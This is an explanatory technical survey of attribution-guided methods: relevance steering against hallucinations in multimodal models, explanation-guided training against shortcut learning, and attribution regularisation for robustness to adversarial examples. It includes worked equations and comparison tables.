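Allouche and Keshet's method against hallucinations raises the picture's relevance without changing the picture itself. They call it LIME, but it is unrelated to the attribution method of the same name by Ribeiro and colleagues. It uses the logit of the token that the model generated, so it doesn't need the correct answer.

For each new token of the answer, AttnLRP computes the relevance Φ of every input token. The method turns these values into shares with a softmax and calculates a loss:

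L = −average over image or audio tokens i of log( exp(Φᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Φₖ/τ) )

The sum over k includes the text tokens, and τ is 0.1. Suppose two image tokens each have a relevance of 0.1 and one text token has 0.3. Each image token's share is about 0.11, so the loss is about 2.24. If each image token's relevance rises to 0.2 and the text token's falls to 0.1, each image token's share rises to about 0.42 and the loss falls to about 0.86.

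Gradient descent reduces this loss by adding small corrections to the keys and values in the attention layers, without changing the model's weights. A second term penalises large changes in the model's predicted probabilities to keep the answer fluent. After seven steps, the model produces its token and the software discards the corrections.

Allouche and Keshet tested this on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph or a sound occurs in a recording. They compared it with other methods that need no training. The photograph results average three sets of questions of increasing difficulty, while the sound results use randomly chosen absent sounds:

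| Model | Questions about | Original accuracy | Best alternative tested | With relevance steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Photographs | 79.8% | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Photographs | 83.7% | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Photographs | 85.3% | none | 86.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Sounds | 56.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| SALMONN | Sounds | 53.9% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

These improvements in accuracy are real, because the procedure doesn't use the correct answer. But methods that don't use relevance achieve much of the same gain for LLaVA-1.5, and the best of them, V-ITI, comes within a point. The newer Qwen2.5-VL improves by only about one point.

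The comparison is similarly close when the models describe whole pictures. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of sentences that named an absent object was 3.4 percentage points lower with relevance steering than with V-ITI. But relevance steering also reduced the share of real objects mentioned from 75.2% to 72%, while V-ITI raised it to 80.4%. Some of the drop in absent objects may therefore come from mentioning fewer objects overall. For Qwen-VL-Chat, 44.2% of sentences named an absent object with V-ITI, compared with 44.5% with relevance steering.

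Allouche and Keshet also checked where the extra relevance went. On 100 questions about objects that were present, the share of LLaVA-1.5's image relevance inside the object's box rose from 27% to 35%, even though the loss treats all image tokens alike. A version given the object's location reached 37%. For Qwen2-Audio, the share within the correct part of the recording rose from 31% to 57%, compared with 58.5% when the method was given the location.

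The boxes come from human annotators, so this is a more independent check than the rise in total image relevance, which the method optimises directly, but it still relies on AttnLRP to measure relevance. The method takes considerably more computation than ordinary decoding, since each of the seven steps per token computes the gradient of a relevance calculation that itself needs a backward pass.

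## Does guiding a network's attributions stop it from using shortcuts?

Masking an input leaves the network's weights unchanged, so a network that relies on grass to recognise cows will still do so on the next unmasked picture. Explanation-guided training tries to change the weights, usually by penalising attributions in the wrong place.

### Right for the Right Reasons

Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed the best-known penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). For each training example, a person supplies a rationale, such as an outline of the cow. Training then minimises

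L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

- The first term is the ordinary classification loss. pₙₖ is the probability that the network gives class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
- The second term is the penalty on attributions. Aₙᵢ is 1 if feature i lies outside the rationale and 0 if it lies inside, so only the input gradients outside the rationale count.
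- The third term keeps the weights θ small, as in much ordinary training.

λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

Suppose a measures how cow-like the animal is, and g is 1 if there is grass and 0 if there isn't. One network computes the cow logit minus the horse logit as 2a + 3g, and another as 5a. For a cow on grass, with a = g = 1, both give 5, which means a 99.3% probability of "cow". The first term, the classification loss, is therefore about 0.007 for both. But the gradient with respect to g in the second term is about −2.96 for the first network and 0 for the second, so the second term adds about 8.8λ₁ to the first network's loss and nothing to the second's.

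However, a network can rely on grass and still avoid the penalty. Take

s(g) = 2·ReLU(g − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(g − 0.75)

This function is 0 without grass and 1 with it, but it is flat at both points. A network that computes 10·s(g) − 5 therefore classifies by grass alone, yet its gradient is zero on every training picture. The penalty constrains only how the network responds to tiny changes around the training examples, while a shortcut usually appears or disappears completely. Experiments are needed to show whether real training finds such solutions.

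### Other attributions and other rationales

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) describes the general form of these methods as the classification loss plus λ times a measure of disagreement between an attribution map and a rationale. Many versions use Grad-CAM instead of the input gradient. The rationale can also come from a source other than an annotator. For example, one network that locates cracks in metal learned from maps of the physical stress around the crack's tip.

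Hila Chefer and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to already trained vision transformers. Their method, RobustViT, fine-tunes the network so that its relevance map covers the object and avoids the background. It needs only about 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, and software can generate the object masks.

Joseph Viviano and colleagues found in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021) that penalties on attributions could improve accuracy under a distribution shift but could reduce it when there was no shift. Networks with better-placed attributions were not necessarily more accurate on the shifted data.

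### Penalising the direction of a shortcut

An object mask helps little when the shortcut is a colour cast, because the tint covers the object too. The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods, which Christopher Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022, look for the shortcut in the network's internal activations instead. They need labels marking which examples contain the shortcut.

Delzer and Bender describe how to find the shortcut's direction. One estimate is the covariance between the activations and the shortcut labels, divided by the variance of the labels. For yes-or-no labels, this equals the average activation for examples with the shortcut minus the average for examples without it. The examples must all come from one class, or the direction will also capture differences between the classes.

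Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the component along this direction. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation without the shortcut, each activation a becomes

a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

With v = (0, 1), z = (1, 0.5) and a = (3, 2), the result is (3, 0.5). The network can no longer use the second number to detect the shortcut. But the projection also removes any evidence about the object that this number carried.

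Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues added in 2024, fine-tunes the network with a penalty:

L = classification loss + λ (∇ₐ[m·f(a)] · v)²

Here f(a) is the list of logits that the later layers compute from a, and m gives each class a weight. If the gradient is (2, 1.5), its component along v is 1.5 and the penalty is λ × 2.25. The penalty resembles that of Ross and colleagues, but it discourages reliance on one known shortcut instead of on every pixel outside the object. Setting a class's weight in m to zero removes the penalty for that class, which helps if the feature is legitimate evidence for it.

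### Three shortcuts and four objectives

Dembinsky and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) tested whether guidance changes which features a network uses or only its attribution maps. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs from CIFAR-10 and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background paired with each type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, compared with the 10% expected from random assignment with ten classes.

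They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, adding one of four objectives to the classification loss:

- *Sufficiency* trains the network to classify a copy of the picture in which only the object remains.
- *Uncertainty* covers the object and trains the network to give every class the same probability.
- *Invariance* penalises the share of the attribution that falls outside the object.
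- *Alignment* penalises the difference between the attribution map and the object mask, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

All four use the same object masks, but only invariance and alignment also use attributions, which here are input gradients. The comparison therefore separates the value of the masks from the value of the attributions.

Sufficiency worked best, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average on test pictures with randomly assigned shortcuts. The gains were clearest for coloured squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. It helped less with colour casts, because a picture of the object alone still has the tint. Invariance and alignment raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, and uncertainty rarely helped. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report choosing each objective's λ by its accuracy on the same test pictures.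 When the shortcut still worked at test time, guidance often lowered accuracy, as we would expect if the network used the shortcut less.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance directly by testing the networks on pictures that showed only the object or only the shortcut, then subtracting the accuracy on shortcuts from the accuracy on objects. A network with 60% accuracy on objects and 80% on shortcuts would score −20 points. Sufficiency again gave the most reliable improvement, mainly for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

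The results for plausibility were the opposite. Invariance and alignment moved up to 14 percentage points more of the attribution onto the object, on average, while sufficiency moved less. The improvement was clearest in maps from the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and weaker in those from occlusion, LIME and SHAP. If the networks had switched from the shortcut to the object, covering the object should have affected their outputs more, and the occlusion maps should have shown this. The uneven improvement suggests that training partly changed the gradients without changing what the network used.

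The fourth measure was faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues replaced pixels in n steps, once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in reverse, and calculated

score = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

Lᵢ is 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after i steps of removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, and 0 if it doesn't. Mᵢ is defined the same way, but with the highest-ranked pixels removed first. The last factor gives the early steps the most weight. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02.

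Faithfulness sometimes fell when the other scores improved. For backgrounds that matched the label 95% of the time, the sufficiency objective improved the ResNet's accuracy and its reliance on the object, but lowered faithfulness for all six attribution methods. For strongly correlated squares, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility but also lowered faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps shifted towards the object more than the network's behaviour did. Networks without guidance could also score well on faithfulness because their maps correctly highlighted the square they relied on.

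The pictures were synthetic, and only input gradients guided the training, so another attribution method might do better. But the result agrees with the warning from Viviano and colleagues, and the experiment directly tested what the networks used.

### Correcting a network with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender, at the Technical University of Berlin, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that explanation-based methods generally beat other corrections. They started with ResNet-18 networks that had already learned a shortcut and tried to repair them using very little data. Most of their datasets had 1,000 pictures, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time in both classes, leaving eight training pictures per class that broke the pattern. In the asymmetric versions, only one class was strongly linked to the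 shortcut.

They compared five methods:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of class and shortcut.
- Group DRO gives more weight to whichever of these groups has the highest loss.
- P-ClArC and RR-ClArC work on the shortcut's direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to change each picture until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then labels the new picture. If the generator has only made a watermark bolder, for example, the face is still not smiling, so the picture joins the training set with its old label.

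The scores are accuracies averaged over the four groups, with correct group labels for the methods that need them:

| Dataset and shortcut | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares (asymmetric) | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, watermark (symmetric) | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
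| Smiling (asymmetric) | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond hair, gender (symmetric) | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond hair (asymmetric) | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital (symmetric) | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Cancer in tissue (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
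| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

Average accuracy over the nine rows is 64.7% without correction, 68.8% with DFR, 71.3% with Group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD.

CFKD had an advantage, however, because its teacher, a network used in place of a human expert, was trained on balanced data that the other methods never received. Bender was also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because it normally uses pictures held back from the original training, but here it had to reuse training pictures, only 32 of them on most datasets.

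A larger practical problem was that every method except CFKD needs group labels, which are rarely available. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which groups attribution maps, but got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. With these labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, which is worse than no correction. On symmetric Squares, it improved accuracy from 79.6% to 86.8%, although its labels were less accurate. Delzer and Bender blame such inconsistent results on the validation data. In the symmetric versions, two groups had only two validation pictures each, so a single picture could change the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, which makes it very hard to choose good settings.

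The Berlin and DFKI results are compatible. Delzer and Bender did not test a penalty on pixel attributions, and their most consistent method adds pictures to the training set, as sufficiency does. In both studies, the best results came from training pictures in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. However, RR-ClArC shows that a penalty on gradients can change a network's behaviour considerably. It may work better than the pixel penalties because it targets a known shortcut, but the two studies' data differ too much to confirm this.

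### Guidance from the parts of an object

Three methods from 2026 report further gains. In each case, the evidence comes from the researchers who developed the method.

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, build on RobustViT but replace the object mask with a mask of telling details, such as a bird's beak and wings. A language model lists the details for each class and a segmentation program finds them in the picture, so nobody has to draw masks. The method then fine-tunes the network on its AttnLRP relevance map Φ, scaled to between 0 and 1:

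L_align = −0.5 × (average of log Φ inside the mask) − 1.2 × (average of log(1 − Φ) outside it)

A background patch with a relevance of 0.9 adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the second average, while a patch with a relevance of 0.1 adds about 0.1. Another term rewards the network for confidence in its predicted class, because accuracy falls sharply without it.

Fine-tuning used 1,500 pictures from half of ImageNet's classes. For the other half, accuracy rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier networks got wrong, and by 6.5 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures barely changed.

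The penalty outside the mask seems to matter more than the reward inside it. Fine-tuning with the full method raised one vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 16.1% to 24.1%, but only to 19.1% without the penalty. Removing the reward made almost no difference on ImageNet-A. Plain object masks achieved most of the gain, although they slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Elisha and colleagues also tested older methods under the same conditions. On pictures of rotated objects, the transformer's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 44.8% with Ross and colleagues' penalty, 51.7% with RobustViT and 52.2% with the new method. This is useful evidence for RobustViT from researchers who didn't develop it.

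These gains are much larger than the 1.6 points in the DFKI study. The relevance maps may be a better guide than input gradients, but the tests also differ. None of the benchmarks contains a known shortcut that the researchers could remove, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the network stopped using one. The figures are also not entirely consistent, since the same kind of transformer scores 54.3% on ObjectNet after fine-tuning in the main results and 42.3% in a later comparison.

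### Using the same evidence after a flip

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, need no rationale. They assume that if someone flips or rotates a picture, the network should use the same parts of it as before. Their method divides the picture into regions and adds them to an empty image one at a time, each time choosing the region that best supports the prediction. It stops when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. After a flip, the network pays a penalty if any other region scores nearly as high as the one that should come next:

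penalty = ReLU(score of other region − score of expected region + δ)

If the expected region scores 0.6, another scores 0.55 and the margin δ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.05.

Unlike Elisha and colleagues, they report a control network that went through ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty:

| Vision transformer | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 81.4% | 36.1% | 16.0% |
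| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.2% | 36.6% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 82.6% | 40.9% | 21.1% |

Fine-tuning alone produced most of the gain on ImageNet-A, but the penalty produced most of it on ObjectNet. For two convolutional networks, average accuracy on transformed pictures rose by only 0.55 and 0.33 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell slightly.

Consistent attributions do not rule out shortcuts, since a network that recognises cows by grass can use the same grass before and after the image is flipped. Jiao and colleagues did not test their method on known shortcuts. Their manuscript is also unfinished and still contains a note to insert the name of a measure once someone has verified it.

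### Choosing which layer to edit

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use attributions to decide where to repair a network. They start with a picture that contains the shortcut and a copy without it, then edit one layer so that it responds the same way to both.

Suppose a layer has weights (1, 3), and the shortcut produces the activation (0, 1). The layer's output is then 3, but we want 0. Subtracting 3 × (0, 1) from the weights gives (1, 0), which removes the response to the shortcut and leaves the response to the activation (1, 0) unchanged. In a real network the activations overlap, so the method adjusts the edit to change other responses as little as possible.

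Yang and colleagues choose which layer to edit by computing Integrated Gradients at every layer, with the picture with the shortcut as the baseline and the clean copy as the input. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so the attributions in each layer add up to the same change in output and the layers can be compared. The method then weights the attributions by the direction of the edit and edits the layer where the weighted attributions are largest.

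One test used photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared only next to benign lesions, so the network had learned to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless:

| Correction | Cleaned pictures used | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20 | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC, which adds the shortcut to every example | 20 | 54.5% | 59.5% | 5.0 |
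| Editing the last layer | 10 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
| Editing the layer chosen by attribution | 10 | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the editing itself, since always editing the last layer reduces the gap from 26 points to 4.5. Choosing the layer by attribution instead reduces it by another 3 points.

In a similar test on CIFAR-10, P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clean pictures of the affected class from 94.4% to 16.9%. But Delzer and Bender found that it helped on all nine of their datasets. They searched for the best layer and retrained the layers after it, which may explain the difference.

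Editing requires someone who already knows the shortcut and can remove it from a few pictures. It also doesn't teach the network anything new about the task. After the best edit, accuracy on lesions without a patch was 61.0%, about the same as before.

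## Are classifiers with clearer attributions harder to attack?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. Throughout training, it alters pictures to fool the network, usually with the many-step PGD attack, and trains the network to classify them correctly. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported that this also changes the network's input gradients. The gradient map tends to show the outline of the object instead of the usual noise, although the training objective includes no explicit term for this.

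If networks with clearer attribution maps tend to be harder to attack, training a network to produce clear maps might also make it harder to attack. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and they disagree about why clear maps and resistance to attack are connected.

### Alignment and distance in a linear classifier

Christian Etmann and colleagues explained the connection in 2019, starting from a linear classifier. Suppose its score is w·x and the predicted class depends on whether the score is positive or negative. The decision boundary is where the score is zero, and the shortest route there runs parallel to w. Moving a distance d along this route changes the score by d‖w‖, so the boundary lies at distance

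d = |w·x| / ‖w‖

The input gradient of this classifier is w, so the formula also measures how well the gradient and the input align. It equals the length of x times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them.

For example, w = (3, 4) has length 5. The input (3, 4) points in the same direction as w and has a score of 25, so its distance from the decision boundary is 25/5 = 5. The input (5, 0) is equally long but less aligned with w. Its score is 15, so its distance is only 3 and it is easier to attack.

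Etmann and colleagues found that the relation is weaker in deep networks. Biases are one reason. If we add a bias of −20 to the score above, the gradient stays the same, but the two inputs now score 5 and −5, so both lie at distance 1.

Curvature is another reason, because the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input. Consider

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1000·ReLU(x₁ − 3.01)

At (3, 4), the gradient is still (3, 4), perfectly aligned with the input. But raising x₁ by only 0.036 makes the score negative.

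How we measure the size of an attack also matters. Most experiments limit the change to each pixel value rather than its overall length. The distance from an input x to a linear classifier's decision boundary is then |w·x| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For the input (3, 4), this distance is 25/7, or about 3.6, with w = (3, 4), but 20/5 = 4 with w = (0, 5). The second classifier is harder to attack under this measure, even though it is less well aligned with the input.

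### Penalising the input gradient

In 2018, Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed training networks to have small input gradients, reviving an idea that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had published in 1992. Their objective is

L = ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖²

where ℓ is the classification loss. Unlike the penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons*, this one covers every pixel and needs no rationale.

An FGSM attack of small size ε raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs, so making these derivatives smaller is a sensible defence. For example, if the derivatives are 0.3 and −0.1 and ε is 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.04.

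The gradient of the loss can shrink just because the network has become more confident. Suppose a classifier has the score kx, the correct class is the positive one, and x = 1. With the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−kx)), the gradient with respect to x has size k/(1 + exp(k)). This is about 0.27 for k = 1 and 0.0005 for k = 10, although the decision boundary is at x = 0 in both cases. A small gradient can therefore make a gradient-based attack fail even when the network is no harder to fool. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 that several published defences had only hidden useful gradients in similar ways. Researchers therefore recommend testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

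In later tests, gradient penalties helped only a little on photographs. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a version of the penalty. The penalty raised accuracy from 29.1% to 31.0% under a PGD attack that could change each colour value by up to 1 step out of 255, and from 4.4% to 5.2% when the attack could change it by up to 3 steps.

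### Penalising changes in the attributions

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, wanted attribution maps that stay the same when someone makes small changes to a picture. They use Integrated Gradients to attribute the change in loss between a picture x and an altered copy x′:

L = ℓ(x) + λ × max over nearby x′ of s(IG(x, x′))

The function s turns the list of attributions into a single size. If s adds them up and λ is 1, completeness gives

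ℓ(x) + max(ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)) = max ℓ(x′)

which is the objective of adversarial training. If we instead estimate Integrated Gradients from the gradient at x alone, suitable choices of s and λ give the gradient penalty.

Large changes can cancel out in a plain sum. If an attack raises the loss by 0.5 through one pixel and lowers it by 0.4 through another, the attributions add up to only 0.1. Chen and colleagues therefore also use the sum of the absolute values, which is 0.9 here. Their IG-NORM objective uses only the sum of absolute values, while IG-SUM-NORM adds it to adversarial training.

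For a linear classifier with the usual losses, taking absolute values makes no difference, because the worst attack moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, which makes all the attributions positive. Chen and colleagues prove that in this case training for stable attributions is the same as training for stable predictions.

In deep networks, more stable attributions do not guarantee more robust predictions. On handwritten digits, IG-NORM kept 71% of the most important pixels in place when an attack targeted the attribution map, compared with 63% for adversarial training. But its accuracy under attacks on the prediction was 81.4%, compared with 92.5% for adversarial training. Poor optimisation may explain part of this gap, since the attribution term was still between 10 and 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1.

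### Aligning the gradient with the picture

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, train directly for the resemblance that Tsipras and colleagues had noticed. Let d be 1 minus the cosine similarity between the picture and a gradient. Their method, ART, adds this term to the classification loss:

L = log(1 + exp(d_true − d_wrong))

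Here d_true uses the gradient of the correct class's logit, and d_wrong uses that of the highest-scoring wrong class. With cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.1, the distances are 0.4 and 0.9, and the term is about 0.47. If the similarities become 0.9 and −0.2, the term falls to about 0.29. ART first alters the picture to make the alignment worse, then computes both this term and the classification loss on the altered picture.

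Singh and colleagues also give a reason to expect stable attributions to protect predictions. If a method satisfies completeness with a fixed baseline, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ Σᵢ |Aᵢ(x) − Aᵢ(x′)|

so the logit cannot change by more than the attributions do in total. This does not apply to gradient maps, which lack completeness. The gradient of 3a + b never changes, for example, but the output can change without limit. The inequality also gives no guarantee for the usual measures of stability, such as the overlap between two sets of top pixels, since the overlap stays perfect if every attribution shrinks to a tenth of its size.

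Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, argue that ART can fail when the object is darker than its surroundings, because it pulls the gradient towards bright pixels. They prefer attributions that concentrate on a few pixels for the correct class and spread evenly for the highest-scoring wrong class. They apply a softmax to each attribution map so that its values sum to one, then train the classifier to move the correct class's map away from a uniform distribution and the wrong class's map towards it.

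The method's second penalty depends on whether an attack weakens or strengthens a pixel's attribution. If the attribution is 0.2 and the attack lowers it by 0.1, the penalty is 0.1. If the attack raises it by 0.1, the penalty is only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The method adds both penalties to a classification loss on attacked pictures, so it already includes a form of adversarial training.

### Accuracy under attack

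The three papers report the following accuracies under PGD attacks on the prediction. Comparisons are fair within a row but not between rows, because the networks and attack settings differ:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Chen and colleagues (IG-SUM-NORM) | Singh and colleagues (ART) | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 0.0% | 92.5% | 88.2% | – | 89.5% |
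| Clothing, small | 0.0% | 73.0% | 70.3% | – | 71.6% |
| Traffic signs, small | 21.1% | 83.2% | 77.1% | – | 82.3% |
| Flowers, small | 0.0% | 41.9% | 47.1% | – | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 0.0% | 44.1% | – | 37.6% | – |
| House numbers, large | 0.0% | 50.1% | – | 43.6% | – |
| Traffic signs, large | 19.9% | 87.5% | – | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| Flowers, large | 0.0% | 69.9% | – | 33.1% | 74.3% |

All three methods are far better than ordinary training, but adversarial training beats them on every dataset except the flower one. The percentages for the small networks trained on flowers are consistent with a test set of 136 pictures, so Chen and colleagues' method would lead there by seven pictures.

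The attribution methods made maps more stable in most cases. On CIFAR-10, an attack on the map left 93% of the top pixels in place with ART, compared with 69% after adversarial training. But stable maps and stable predictions don't always occur together. On house numbers, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 50.1% but reduced the overlap between maps from 60% to 40%.

ART's gradients were also better aligned with CIFAR-10 pictures than those of the adversarially trained network. Alignment alone would therefore have wrongly predicted that ART would do better under the attack in the table, which limited the change to each colour value. When Singh and colleagues instead limited the length of the whole change, ART did better, scoring 39.7% against 29.7%. This reversal is consistent with the linear example, which connects alignment to distance only when we measure distance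 by length.

ART probably does make classifiers harder to attack. Increasing the PGD attack from 40 to 500 steps lowered accuracy only from 37.6% to 37.2%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients left accuracy at 44.7% on a sample of 1,000 pictures. If ART only made gradients less useful to an attacker, the gradient-free attack should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

### Does alignment cause robustness?

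In 2023, Roy Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers, without adversarial examples, to match their input gradients to target directions that look meaningful to people. The classifiers became considerably more resistant to attack, and better alignment led to more resistance. The researchers concluded that making gradients more meaningful makes a classifier more robust, and that making a classifier more robust also makes its gradients more meaningful.

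Suraj Srinivas, Sebastian Bordt and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed a common explanation in the same year. Real pictures fill only a small part of the input space, called the data manifold. The three researchers argue that gradients look meaningful when a network responds more to changes along this manifold than to changes that lead off it.

Suppose x₂ is always zero in real data, and a classifier labels inputs by the sign of x₁ + kx₂. Changing k doesn't affect its accuracy. At the input (1, 0), the gradient is (1, k) and the decision boundary is at distance 1/√(1 + k²). With k = 10, the gradient points mostly away from the line x₂ = 0, where the data lie, and a change of length 0.1 is enough to flip the label. With k = 0, the gradient points along that line, and the attacker must move the input a distance of 1. Reducing k therefore makes the gradient look clearer and the classifier harder to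 attack.

This account can also explain the result of Ganz and colleagues. Target directions that resemble real pictures lie close to the manifold, so training a gradient to match them reduces its off-manifold part, which is k in the example. The remaining dispute is over what a clear map proves about a network someone else trained. The function with a sharp bend at x₁ = 3.01 has a perfectly aligned gradient at (3, 4), yet an attacker can flip the label of that point with a tiny change. To judge a network's robustness, we would need to check the gradients throughout the neighbourhood or attack the network directly.

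Harshay Shah, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli tested in 2021 whether gradients highlight the features that determine the label. They built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image stacks a handwritten digit and a meaningless block in random order. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both, a problem they called feature leakage, while those of adversarially trained networks mostly highlighted the digit.

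The gradient may be faithful even though it highlights the block. In other pictures, a digit appears where the block is, so the network has to respond to pixels there. An attacker can use this sensitivity. Adversarial training appears to reduce it, which would make the map clearer and the network more resistant to attack.

### Smoothing the input density

The method that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024 penalises an average gradient:

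L = ℓ + λ‖Σᵢ pᵢ∇ₓfᵢ(x)‖

fᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability. The sum is the gradient of log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ), which the researchers interpret as the log of the network's implicit estimate of how common the input is, up to a constant. They expect unreliable features to make this density uneven, so they train the network to smooth it.

The penalty limits terms shared by all the logits, such as the sky term that cancelled in the softmax, but it can fail to penalize a sensitive decision. If two logits are 10a and −10a, both probabilities are one half at a = 0, so the gradients, 10 and −10, average to zero even though the difference between the logits changes by 20 for each unit of a.

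On CIFAR-100, density smoothing outperformed the gradient penalty, with 41.1% accuracy under PGD changes of 1 step compared with 31.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures matched that of the unpenalised network. Yang and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes one without gradients. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 25.3% under PGD and 24.4% under AutoAttack. The small difference is evidence against hidden gradients, though neither attack was adapted to this defence.

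They compared density smoothing with adversarial training only on BlockMNIST:

| Training | Feature leakage | Accuracy, attack limited by length | Accuracy, attack limited per pixel | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 73.6% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 3.46 | 83.5% | 21.1% | 94.6% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 3.32 | 87.5% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 2.31 | 92.8% | 28.1% | 99.0% |
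| Density smoothing | 2.26 | 85.4% | 29.4% | 93.1% |

Density smoothing had the least leakage, but PGD training resisted one attack better and the other nearly as well, and it was almost six points more accurate on ordinary pictures. The leakage score is also hard to compare between networks. It measures the size of the block's attributions, so halving every logit would halve the score without changing any prediction. Yang and colleagues themselves recommend adversarial training as a defence when enough computing power is available.

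### Refinement guided by LIME

In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) use LIME to look for features that make a network vulnerable. They flag a feature if its attribution is high but a stronger ResNet-50 doesn't support it, if its gradient is unusually large, or if its attribution varies a lot between altered copies of the image. They then mask the flagged features, penalise their gradients and retrain the network, repeating the cycle several times.

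On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a PGD attack of size 0.01 from 44.1% to 71.4%. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under the same attack from 23.1% to 42.0%. These gains are much larger than those Longwei Wang's earlier group obtained with Grad-CAM masks.

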